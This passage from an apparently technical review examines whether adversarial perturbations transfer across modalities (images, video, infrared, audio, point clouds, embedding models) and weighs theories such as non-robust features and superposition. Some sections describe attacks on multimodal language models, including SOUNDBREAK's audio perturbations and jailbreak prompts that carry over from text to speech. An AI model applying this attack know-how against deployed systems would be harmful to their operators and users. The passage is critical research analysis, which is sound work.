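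In the examples Bian and colleagues show, the perturbations for visible-light images followed the shape of the person and contained fine texture, while those for near-infrared and thermal images were mostly texture. This would make sense if texture were the main thing the modalities share, but the pattern is an impression from a few examples, and each generator was trained on its own kind of image.

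In *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification*, Su, Li and Gong (2024) designed clothing patches to disrupt edges, a low-level feature. They consider edges the most obvious feature that visible and infrared pictures of a person share.

1. A ready-made edge detector turns each picture into five maps of its edges, from fine to coarse.
2. An encoder, trained on both visible and infrared pictures, combines the maps into a list of features. Its training objective brings the features of the same person in the two modalities together and pushes those of different people apart.
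3. A generator turns a person's edge features into a patch. It learns to make patches that move the features of the visible picture away from those of the same person's infrared picture.

The method does not use the re-identification model under attack. Su and colleagues report that the patches considerably worsened the results of existing visible-infrared models on two datasets, and that they also tried the patches on real clothing. They reason that the more a model depends on edges, the more such a patch should harm it.

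This attack comes closer to testing the low-level explanation than the video studies do, because the attacker chose the feature in advance. If a patch aimed only at edges misleads models that weren't used to design it, those models probably use edges. But unlike a small change to every pixel, a patch hides part of the person. It also adds new textures and contrasts along with the new edges, and any of these changes could mislead a model. The encoder also received both modalities as input, so this too is joint optimisation. And even if an attack designed around edges transfers because of them, ordinary gradient-based perturbations may transfer for another reason.

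### From spectrogram to waveform

The music experiment by Koerich and colleagues counts as transfer between two forms of input because they computed the perturbations on the spectrogram network and did not adjust them for the waveform network. They trained both networks from random weights on GTZAN, which has 1,000 30-second clips in ten genres.

Koerich and colleagues report in their abstract that the spectrogram network's accuracy fell from 81.87 to 12.09 per cent and the waveform network's from 78.29 to 27.91 per cent, but the two drops are not comparable because they come from different attacks. The first comes from mel spectrograms attacked with repeated small steps (BIM), which were never tested on the waveform network because mel spectrograms convert back into sound so poorly. The second comes from ordinary spectrograms attacked with one large step (FGSM). The next table shows accuracy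 for ordinary spectrograms only. In every case the network classified 21 overlapping segments of a clip, and a majority vote decided the clip's label. The last column compares the level of the music with that of the added noise, so a higher number means quieter noise.

| Attack | Spectrogram network | Waveform network, reconstructed audio | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.84% | 78.49% | Over 90 dB |
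| FGSM | 17.35% | 28.00% | 14.6 dB |
| BIM | 11.58% | 33.85% | 20.2 dB |

By the same calculation as for the video models, FGSM succeeded on at least 77 per cent of the clips that the spectrogram network had classified correctly and at least 64 per cent of those that the waveform network had classified correctly. BIM succeeded on at least 85 and 57 per cent, respectively.

BIM therefore did more damage than FGSM to the surrogate and less to the target, the same pattern as between image classifiers. Overfitting to the surrogate would explain this, but BIM's perturbation may instead have transferred less well because it was quieter. By the paper's formula, the amplitude of BIM's noise was about 10 per cent of the music's, compared with about 19 per cent for FGSM's.

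The perturbation's loudness is also the main reason to doubt the overall result. Koerich and colleagues played pairs of clean and perturbed clips to four listeners, who on average noticed a difference in every pair. Most described it as a small background noise that left the genre easy to recognise. A network trained on clean recordings might lose accuracy under any noise of that level, and the paper does not report a test with random noise. Some of the drop to 28 per cent may therefore come from noise in general rather than from what the perturbation disrupted in the spectrogram network.

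In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, by contrast, perturbations from spectrogram models were least effective against raw-audio models. Koerich and colleagues' waveform network starts with a fixed filter bank, which may explain the difference. If so, transfer in their study depended on a similarity that the network's designers had built in.

The two networks started from separate random weights, so neither inherited anything from the other that could explain the result. But both learned the same ten genres from the same recordings, so their shared training remains a possible cause.

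### Point clouds

A point cloud of a chair might be an unordered set of 1,024 points (x, y, z) sampled from its surface. An image perturbation makes each pixel brighter or darker, and there is no obvious way to convert that into a change in a point's position. Rendering the shape as a picture, as Naseer and colleagues did, avoids the problem only because the target model then receives the picture instead of the points.

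Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, studied transfer from one point-cloud model to another. They describe such transfer as still "highly limited" compared with images, and attribute this to the irregular, unordered form of the data. If perturbations transfer poorly between two models that take the same point clouds, perturbations made for images are likely to transfer to point-cloud models no better.

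Their attack rests on an observation about what the models share. They scored every point in a cloud by its importance to each model's decision and marked the 200 most important. Different models marked largely the same regions, such as the nose, wings and tail of an aeroplane. The attack therefore does three things at once:

- it raises the surrogate's loss on the correct label
- it suppresses the features of a middle layer, giving most weight to those with the largest influence on the decision
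- it keeps the changed points close to the original surface

Pang and colleagues report that this attack transferred much better than five earlier ones, with PointNet, two versions of PointNet++ and DGCNN each serving in turn as surrogate and target. They attribute the transfer to features that the models share. These features include parts of objects, such as wings, which are not low-level because a model needs information from many neighbouring points to recognise them. The evidence that the models share features is also mostly visual comparison of coloured point clouds, so it remains unclear how much two models overlap on a typical object and whether pairs with more overlap show more transfer.

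### Shared embedding spaces

An attack might pass between modalities in a shared embedding space, such as that of ImageBind or AudioCLIP. Zhang and colleagues perturbed photographs, sounds and thermal images with full access to the model under attack, but they tested transfer only with photographs.

In these tests, the attacker picks a random label for each of 100 ImageNet pictures and perturbs the picture by at most 16/255 until the surrogate places it close to the text of that label. The attack succeeds if the target model also gives the picture the chosen label. The study used a ViT and a ResNet-50 version of OpenCLIP, a family of image-text models. The table gives the success rate in per cent, with a dash where surrogate and target are the same.

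| Computed on | ImageBind | OpenCLIP ViT | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 100 | – | 1 | 0 |
| AudioCLIP | 0 | 0 | – | 92 |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0 | 0 | 88 | – |
| Both OpenCLIP models | 100 | – | 90 | – |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbations transfer well within an architecture but not across architectures. However, the two models in each successful pair are related through CLIP as well as sharing an architecture. ImageBind builds on a ViT version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP builds on a ResNet-50 version.

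The AudioCLIP results suggest that the family relationship matters more. The figures in the table are for a partly trained checkpoint, which its developers released for compatibility with CLIP. When Zhang and colleagues tried the final checkpoint, the perturbations did not transfer. Both checkpoints have the same architecture, so a shared architecture was not enough for transfer. They differ in how far training on sound had moved the model away from CLIP.

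In the last row of the table, the two surrogates include a relative of each target, which weakens the case for treating the result as a solution to the architecture problem, as Zhang and colleagues do. The ViT version alone reached 100 per cent on ImageBind, and the ResNet-50 version alone reached 88 per cent on AudioCLIP. Computing one perturbation on both gave 100 and 90 per cent, which is what one would expect from combining the two results. A better test of whether several surrogates help across architectures would use a target related to none of them.

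Amazon's Titan, a commercial model whose design is secret, may be such a target. Only 3 per cent of the perturbations worked on it directly. When Zhang and colleagues started a search from these perturbations, querying Titan thousands of times per picture, the rate rose to 42 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a search from scratch. The perturbations had apparently moved the pictures part of the way towards the chosen labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Titan may itself derive partly from CLIP, so even this modest effect may be transfer between related models.

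The table reports a targeted attack, which succeeds only when the target model gives the chosen label, whereas I2V counts any wrong label as a success. A perturbation that scores 0 per cent in the table may still have changed the model's label, and could score well on I2V's measure. These results therefore do not show that image perturbations transfer less well between embedding models than from image models to video models.

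### Sound in models that also take video and text

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) perturbed only the soundtracks of videos and asked models questions about the videos. They computed a single ten-second perturbation, repeated it to match the length of each clip and mixed it into the sound. Their main surrogate was VideoLLaMA2, and they also used Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. All three take sound, video and text. The perturbation enters every target as sound, so "cross-modal" again describes its effect on answers that also depend on the picture.

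With full access to VideoLLaMA2, an attack that combined six objectives changed 96.03 per cent of the model's correct answers on AVQA, a set of questions about everyday videos. An attack that only pushed the audio encoder's output away from its clean value changed 89.12 per cent. Hussain and colleagues conclude that transfer to other models is limited, but their main transfer table covers a third attack, which lowered the probability of the correct answer. This version of it changed only 10.27 per cent of VideoLLaMA2's answers.

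| Tested on | Computed on VideoLLaMA2 | Computed on Qwen 2.5 Omni | Computed on Qwen 3 Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.27% | 1.97% | 1.80% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 4.61% | 5.10% | 3.80% |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 3.62% | 1.12% | 4.40% |

An attack that fails nine times out of ten on its own surrogate is weak evidence about transfer. Some of these results are also not low in relative terms. The perturbation computed on Qwen 3 Omni did nearly as well on Qwen 2.5 Omni (3.80 per cent) as on its own surrogate (4.40 per cent). The same type of attack, trained for longer, changed up to 93.15 per cent of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers and would have been a much better test.

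The study also measured how far the encoder attack moved the outputs of other audio encoders, using the cosine between clean and perturbed outputs. The perturbation from VideoLLaMA2 reduced the cosine to 0.50 on its own encoder. For the other encoders, the text and the table conflict on which model is the surrogate and which is the target. The table has a row but no column for PANN, a separate convolutional network for labelling sounds, so the rows are presumably the targets. On that reading, VideoLLaMA2's perturbation reduced the cosine to 0.62 on PANN, 0.77 on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 0.96 on Qwen 3 Omni. The small effect on Qwen 3 Omni may not be a failure to transfer, because its encoder may be hard to disturb: its own perturbation lowered the cosine only to 0.93.

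There is also evidence that the perturbations overfit to the sounds used to compute them. When the encoder attack was computed on AVQA, it changed 89.12 per cent of answers on that dataset but 12.92 per cent on Music-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances. When it was computed on Music-AVQA for the same model, it changed 89.07 per cent of answers there and 2.30 per cent on AVQA. Overfitting may also make a perturbation fail on another model, whatever features the two models share.

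These perturbations are large. Hussain and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3 to 1.0 to a waveform whose values run from −1 to 1. The noise from the encoder attack had about one and a half times the energy of the original sound, and the noise from the combined attack had about four times. A listener would very probably notice noise this strong, but Hussain and colleagues describe the distortion as low because a similarity measure designed for pictures gave low values when they applied it to the spectrograms.

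### Speech recognition

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain and colleagues added perturbations computed on VideoLLaMA2 to recorded speech and gave it to Whisper, a speech-recognition system that was not used to compute them. The encoder attack raised Whisper's word error rate by about 96 percentage points, the strongest transfer result in the paper. Hussain and colleagues play this result down and attribute it to the amount of distortion.

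Their measurements don't quite fit that explanation. Another of their attacks, which reduced VideoLLaMA2's attention to the picture, distorted the sound nearly as much as the encoder attack did. The signal-to-noise ratio was −1.02 dB for the attention attack and −1.77 dB for the encoder attack, and the two scored 0.07 and 0.08 on the similarity measure. Yet the attention attack raised Whisper's error rate by only 10 points. The combined attack was much noisier than either and raised the error rate by 49 points. Something other than loudness seems to have transferred from VideoLLaMA2's audio encoder to Whisper. It might be a shared response to simple sound patterns, though the experiment doesn't identify it.

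Earlier work on speech recognition found much less transfer. *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren et al., 2021) reported that gradient-based perturbations computed on one speech recogniser generally failed on another, even when the two had the same architecture and training data. If transfer can fail between such similar models, shared low-level features are not sufficient for it.

Those attacks are less directly comparable with attacks on images because they had to make the target transcribe one particular sentence with every word right. If each of ten words had a 90 per cent chance of carrying over, independently of the others, the whole sentence would do so only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). An attack on an action-recognition model can succeed with any wrong label. Hussain and colleagues only tried to cause errors when they tested Whisper, which may explain much of the contrast.

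*Watch What You Pre-train For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) later showed that targeted attacks, which aim to make a recogniser output a chosen sentence, can also transfer between recognisers that first learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech, such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. The paper traced the effect mainly to this form of training. Older recognisers presumably responded to similar simple patterns in sound, so the change in training seems to explain why targeted attacks transfer between the newer ones.

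### From text to speech

Some attacks still work in another modality because they depend on the meaning of the input. Chen and colleagues found in *The Alignment Curse* that written prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training often still work when converted to speech. The converted prompts do about as well as attacks designed for audio, or better.

Their analysis compares the internal representations that written and spoken versions of the same prompts produce in the middle and later layers of a model. Let δ be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of representations, a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are identical. For any type of response U, the probabilities that the model gives such a response then satisfy

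|P(U | speech) − P(U | text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

If δ is 0.02, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. If the written prompts produce a type of response 60 per cent of the time, the spoken ones would produce it between 50 and 70 per cent of the time. At δ = 2 the limit is 1, which is uninformative because no two probabilities can differ by more than that. Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence for attacks that did transfer and found that it can be small enough for the limit to be informative. They claim only that close representations are sufficient for transfer, and allow that transfer may have other causes.

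This argument does not depend on low-level features. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that transcribes speech and passes the transcript to a language model. If the transcript is accurate, δ is zero and the attack transfers completely, even though written text and sound have no simple patterns in common. A very different voice would change almost every acoustic detail but not the result, as long as the words remained clear. This attack is the opposite of an adversarial perturbation, which changes the details of an input without changing its meaning.

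### Pairs that still need a test

None of the studies discussed here tests whether a perturbation computed on a model trained on photographs transfers to a model trained on sound. Koerich and colleagues used attack methods from image research, but their surrogate was trained on spectrograms. The data formats would not prevent such a test, because a spectrogram is a two-dimensional array like a greyscale picture, and other researchers have classified spectrograms with AlexNet and GoogLeNet, both designed for photographs. The difference in labels would not prevent it either, because I2V needs no labels and could use an ImageNet model to perturb a jazz recording.

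Transfer from visible to infrared pictures also needs a test in which the attacker uses no infrared pictures. To test transfer from photographs to point clouds, researchers would first have to choose a rule for converting pixel changes into point movements. In shared embedding spaces, Zhang and colleagues tested whether perturbed pictures transfer from one model to another, but they did not test this for perturbed sounds or thermal images.

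Of these, transfer from photographs to sound would tell us the most about low-level features. Photograph and sound models learn from different data for different purposes, and researchers can train them from separate random weights. Their inputs still share features such as edges, because the onset of a note appears in a spectrogram as a sharp vertical edge.

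## Why would shared features make a perturbation transfer?

An image model and an audio model that both detect edges share a low-level feature. But a perturbation that removes an edge won't necessarily cause errors in both, because the result also depends on how each model's later layers use the edge.

### Shared early layers, different later layers

In the simplest case, the surrogate and the target compute exactly the same features φ(x) in their early layers and then apply different later layers, h_s and h_t. Their outputs are h_s(φ(x)) and h_t(φ(x)). A perturbation δ changes the features by

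Δφ = φ(x + δ) − φ(x)

and the later layers of both models receive this same change. If Δφ is zero, neither output changes, however much the pixels did. If Δφ is large, both outputs may change, but the target errs only if its own later layers turn the change into a wrong answer.

The target's gradient, g_t, shows when that happens. As on the surrogate, a small δ raises the loss by about the dot product of the gradient and the perturbation, g_t · δ. The first-order condition for transfer is that this product is positive and large enough to push the input across the target's decision boundary. The attacker, however, chose δ using the surrogate's gradient g_s. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε, the best single step on the surrogate is ε g_s / ‖g_s‖, and it raises the target's loss by about

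ε ‖g_t‖ cos(g_s, g_t)

The cosine of the angle between the two gradients measures their alignment. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the budget instead limits the change to each pixel, transfer depends on how much the two gradients agree in sign, as with the weights of linear models.

The same rise in the target's loss is also approximately u_t · Δφ, where u_t is the gradient of that loss with respect to the shared features and Δφ is the change in those features caused by the perturbation. Δφ is the same for both models, but u_t depends on the target's later layers.

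For example, a picture with two pixels of values 10 and 6 has a brightness of 16 (their sum) and an edge strength of 4 (the first minus the second). Each model below computes both features and answers correctly if its score is above zero. With ε = 2, the best attack on the surrogate lowers the first pixel by 2 and raises the second by 2. Both pixels become 8, so the edge strength falls to 0 and the brightness stays at 16.

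| Model | Score | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | edge − 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Target A | edge + 0.25 × brightness − 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Target B | 0.5 × brightness − edge − 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Target C | 0.25 × brightness − 2 | 2 | 2 |

The attack transfers to target A but fails on target C, which ignores edges. It raises target B's confidence in the correct answer, because target B treats an edge as evidence against that answer. All four models have identical features, so even a perfect feature-similarity score would not guarantee transfer.

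Sharing features makes strong alignment between two models' gradients more likely, but the alignment can be positive or negative. In a picture with 150,528 pixel values, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine magnitude of about 1/√150,528, or 0.003. Suppose both models depended on the picture only through the same 100 features, each responding equally strongly to its own independent pattern of pixels. Both gradients would then lie in the same 100 dimensions, and the typical magnitude would rise to about 1/√100, or 0.1, but the cosine would still be negative as often as positive. Early layers may not restrict the gradients to so few dimensions. The first layer of a standard ResNet turns the 150,528 values into 64 maps of 112 × 112, or 802,816 numbers, although its filters do respond more strongly to some patterns than to others.

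I2V moves shared features far from their clean values, which is likely to lower the correct class's score in any target that classified the clean frames correctly. This partly avoids the problem of direction. A video target's loss also rises by the sum of one dot product per frame, so a weak alignment can add up to a large effect over 32 frames if it has the same sign in most of them.

### Why would separately trained models agree?

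Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that separately trained models agree because they learn from the same patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its average product with the label is positive:

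E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones.

Part of their analysis shows why a model might even prefer non-robust features. They consider two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best linear classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ, so if the input numbers vary independently, each one's weight is its mean in the first class divided by its variance.

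Suppose the first number averages ±10 with a standard deviation of 10, and the second averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The weights are 10/100 = 0.1 and 1/0.25 = 4. A typical input from the positive class, (10, 1), scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering both numbers by 2 gives (8, −1), which scores 0.8 − 4 = −3.2, even though the first number has changed by only a fifth of its standard deviation. Another model trained on enough examples of the same classes would learn nearly the same weights, so the perturbation would fool it too. The equivalent in the two-pixel example would be training data in which edges really do indicate the correct class, so that no accurate model would use them as target B does.

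To test whether real networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looked wrong:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, choose a new class, either at random or by always moving to the next class in the list.
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the ResNet-50 output the new class.
4. Add the perturbation and relabel the image with the new class.
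5. Train a new classifier on these images and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet with its animal classes merged into nine groups. The table shows percentage accuracy on the ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
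| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, next-class labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 per cent. The perturbations therefore contained patterns that also predict the true class in ordinary images.

The next-class version is the stricter test. With random labels, a picture's visible content should be almost uninformative, but a small correlation with the new label can remain. With next-class labels, a classifier that learns from visible content will mislabel ordinary images. If every training picture labelled "cat" shows a bird, it will call ordinary birds cats. The CIFAR-10 classifier gave the shifted label for 16.2 per cent of ordinary test images, but it gave the true label for 43.7 per cent.

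Ilyas and colleagues then rebuilt the dataset using an adversarially trained model, which had learned from perturbed images and so relied less on non-robust features. A classifier trained on the new dataset gave the true label for 5.8 per cent of test images and the shifted label for 65.5 per cent. The earlier result therefore depended on the non-robust features of the model that made the perturbations.

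To connect this to transfer, they trained five architectures on the next-class dataset made with the ResNet-50. They also trained the same architectures normally and attacked them with perturbations computed on the ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled images also tended to be fooled more often, including by targeted attacks. The paper plots the five points but gives no correlation coefficient.

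Five data points are limited evidence, and a third factor could produce the same pattern. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might both learn more easily from ResNet-50's perturbations and be more vulnerable to them. The experiment shows that learning from perturbations correlates with being fooled by them, but not whether the data or the architecture is responsible.

### Perturbations that carry no useful features

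Preetum Nakkiran replied that adversarial examples can also simply be a model's errors. As Ilyas and colleagues describe his experiment, he designed perturbations not to transfer and found that training on images with those perturbations did not produce a good classifier. A model can therefore have weaknesses that don't correspond to any useful pattern in the data.

Ilyas and colleagues accept this and take it as support for their view, because the perturbations that failed to transfer were also the ones without useful features. They therefore claim only that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability and a likely cause of transfer. This also limits what we can infer from a failed attack. A perturbation may fail on a video model because the two models share no features, or because it exploited an error specific to the image model, as the overfitted attacks in earlier sections may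 have done.

### Do non-robust features depend on the training objective?

If non-robust features are real patterns in the data, we might expect models trained for other purposes to learn them too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four kinds of training. Supervised training uses labels. In contrastive training, a model learns to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and in diffusion training, it learns to remove added noise.

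They made one dataset with the robust features of a supervised model and another with its non-robust features. They trained models on each dataset with all four objectives, then trained a linear classifier on the features each model learned. Their main measure is relative usefulness, the classifier's accuracy divided by its accuracy when the model learns from ordinary images instead.

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features had a relative usefulness of 0.645 under supervised training but only 0.141 under diffusion training. Robust features scored 0.880 and 0.861, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four objectives was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones.

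The same happened when the non-robust features came from models trained without labels. On CIFAR-10, a contrastive model that learned from another contrastive model's non-robust features reached 60.02 per cent accuracy. With the same features, supervised training reached 18.71 per cent and masked image modelling reached 10.09 per cent, which is about chance. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training objective and are not useful in general.

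That conclusion may be too strong. In the main experiment, each non-robust image looks like a random picture from another class, with the useful pattern added faintly on top. Training a model to fill in or clean up such an image mostly rewards learning the visible picture, with little reward for learning the faint pattern. The experiment shows that models trained this way don't learn the pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern fails to predict the label.

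In their experiments, perturbations transferred well among a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network, all trained with labels. They transferred poorly between models trained with different objectives, even when both were ResNets. If this holds across modalities, the training objective may affect transfer more than the architecture does.

A smaller experiment comes close to the case of shared early layers. Li and colleagues attacked with a contrastive loss and measured the effect on a linear classifier, apparently using the same contrastive model for both. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.51 per cent without an attack. The full contrastive attack reduced it only to 70.31 per cent, while an attack that pushed the perturbed features away from the clean ones reduced it to 33.20 per cent. If the features were the same in both cases, the choice of attack explains the difference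 in accuracy.

The feature-pushing attack closely resembles I2V and the attack that Naseer and colleagues ran on DINO. This resemblance may explain why a model trained without labels was a good surrogate for video classifiers. So poor transfer between training objectives may be partly due to how the attacker uses the surrogate.

### Small parts of visible patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are small parts of recognisable patterns, such as the whiskers of a cat, rather than artefacts of a dataset. These parts are too small to mean much alone, but they predict the class because they appear with the rest of the animal.

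They trained a classifier on perturbed and relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that mainly non-robust features would help it predict the labels. They then built test images that should contain only robust features. For each original test image, they took an unrelated picture and changed it until an adversarially trained model gave it nearly the same features as the original. If non-robust features came from separate artefacts, the classifier should do no better than chance on these images.

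On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10 per cent, the classifier trained with random new labels scored between 21.4 and 23.4 per cent on four such test sets. With next-class labels, which rule out most help from visible content, it scored between 11.1 and 14.3 per cent. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where Springer and colleagues put chance at about 11 per cent, the scores ranged from 24.3 to 31.4 per cent with random labels and from 21.8 to 24.4 per cent with next-class labels.

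The CIFAR-10 result with next-class labels is stronger than its small margin above chance suggests. A classifier that had learned the visible content under shifted labels would score below chance. This one also reached only 21.9 per cent on ordinary test images, so its accuracy could not fall far. A weakness of the test is that the adversarially trained model may have kept some non-robust features and introduced them into the test images.

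The argument implies that attackers' perturbations should transfer better if they are made on an adversarially trained surrogate. Fooling such a surrogate requires a change to the larger pattern, which is likely to alter many of its parts and so affect more models, whereas an ordinary surrogate can be fooled by changes to a few small parts that other models may not use. Springer and colleagues report better transfer from adversarially trained surrogates in both targeted and untargeted attacks.

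### Features that share dimensions

The accounts so far say little about how a network stores its features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, suggest that vulnerability comes from storing too many features in too few dimensions. Suppose a layer represents each feature i as a direction vᵢ of length 1, and aᵢ is how active the feature is. The layer's activations are the sum of all aᵢvᵢ. Reading off feature j gives

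vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

where h is the list of activations. If the directions were perpendicular, the second term would be zero. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, so a network that stores more features than that must let some overlap. This is superposition, and the second term is the interference it causes. Interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly so that their effects add up.

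Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. Input number i is evidence for class i, and the network stores that evidence and reads out the class along the same direction, vᵢ. In both networks below, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). The best perturbation for moving an input from class 1 to class 2 changes each input number i in proportion to vᵢ · (v₂ − v₁).

| Network | v₃ | Best change to the three input numbers |
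|---|---|---|
| A | (0.71, 0.71) | −1, +1, 0 |
| B | (0.71, −0.71) | −1, +1, −1.41 |

In network B, evidence for class 3 also favours class 1 over class 2, so an attack that pushes B from class 1 towards class 2 reduces that evidence. Reducing it in network A has no effect on the choice between classes 1 and 2. The cosine between the perturbations computed on A and B is 0.71. By the first-order condition, the perturbation computed on B therefore raises the score of class 2 relative to class 1 in network A by 71 per cent as much as the best perturbation of the same length.

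The best perturbation depends on how the feature directions overlap, not on their exact positions. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the dot products between directions are the same in both networks, and so is the best perturbation. Two networks can therefore be vulnerable to the same attack without sharing any activations, as long as their features overlap in the same way.

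Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small networks that had to name the class with the most evidence. They controlled which inputs tended to be active together and compared networks trained from different random starting weights. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33 per cent transferred. When the correlations linked all classes in a circle, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent transferred. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

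Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate activations into features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained models more accurately, which is consistent with less superposition. Repeated-step attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis didn't test transfer, but they suggest that superposition also explains the relabelling experiment, because perturbations activate mixtures of useful features from which a new classifier can learn.

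The evidence from image classifiers is less convincing than that from small networks. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlap between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with how an attack affected the other classes. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16 and the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12.

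Yet accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 per cent with two dimensions to 13.8 per cent with ten. Stevinson and colleagues use this to argue that the vulnerability doesn't come from reduced capacity. It also counts against the idea that overlap in this layer causes most of the vulnerability, since removing much of the overlap barely helped. Overlap in earlier layers might still matter, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition can cause vulnerability.

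They also found that vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged their classes similarly each time, probably because they confused the same pairs of classes. Transformers first trained on much larger image collections and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 made almost no mistakes, and their arrangements varied randomly. If matching interference in this layer makes attacks transfer, perturbations should transfer less well between the more accurate models.

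### What would each account predict for two modalities?

All these accounts allow some transfer for image and video models. They differ more clearly on whether a perturbation computed on photographs would work on spectrograms.

If shared early layers were enough for a perturbation to transfer, an attack that distorts a photograph model's features should also harm a spectrogram model that relies on the same edge features, even if the two were trained for unrelated tasks. A targeted attack should do no better than chance at producing its chosen output in the spectrogram model, because nothing would make the later layers of the two models shift in the same direction.

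Ilyas and colleagues' account also requires faint patterns that predict corresponding labels in the two datasets. This is plausible for photographs and video, since a pattern that indicates a baseball in a photograph may also indicate throwing in a clip. Extending the relabelling test to video could check this. Such patterns are much less plausible for photographs and music, where no ImageNet class corresponds to jazz. The account therefore predicts little transfer to spectrograms beyond the effect of ordinary noise.

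Li and colleagues' results suggest that changing the training objective would reduce transfer more than changing the architecture. If so, perturbations that raise the loss of a classifier trained on labelled images should work better on a video classifier trained with labels than on a video model trained to fill in hidden parts of clips, even if the second model's architecture is closer to the image classifier's. The difference should be smaller for attacks like I2V.

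If Springer and colleagues are right, an adversarially trained image model should be a better surrogate for attacking video models than an ordinary one. Its perturbations should also transfer better between visible and infrared pictures when the larger pattern, such as a person's outline, appears in both. A perturbation that depends on the colour of clothing should fail on infrared pictures whichever surrogate produced it.

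Under the superposition account, transfer depends on which features occur together. Objects that appear together in photographs often appear together in video frames, so image and video models might develop similar interference. Spectrograms contain different combinations of patterns, such as a note and its overtones, so a photograph model and a music model might arrange their later features differently and share few weaknesses, even if their edge detectors are identical.

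None of these accounts requires the shared features to be low-level. Whether a feature is non-robust depends on how easily a perturbation can reverse its relation to the label, not on the layer that computes it or the area it covers. For example, an edge between pure black and pure white and a faint texture with a contrast of 4 steps are both low-level features. A perturbation budget of 16 steps per pixel can easily reverse the texture, but can reduce the edge's contrast only from 255 to 223. A feature that compares faint patterns in opposite corners of a picture would be as easy to reverse as the texture, but only a late layer could compute it.

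## Do image and video models share low-level features, and does transfer require it?

Wei and colleagues attribute I2V's success to the similarity they measured between the features of image and video models. Later work has built on this explanation, including *Cross-Modal Transferable Image-to-Video Attack on Video Quality Metrics* (2025), which bases an attack on models that score video quality on the similarity of low-level features in images and videos. But unrelated networks could produce much the same measurements as Wei and colleagues found, and two networks can share every adversarial perturbation even if a direct comparison of their features finds no similarity.

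### The cosine measurements

In earlier work, attackers who started from an image model's perturbations needed fewer queries to fool a video model. Wei and colleagues took this as a hint that the two kinds of model have similar intermediate features, and checked it as follows:

1. Run 400 randomly chosen Kinetics clips through an image model and a video model.
2. Take the activations of one layer from each model and average them over the clips.
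3. Compute the cosine between the two averaged lists.

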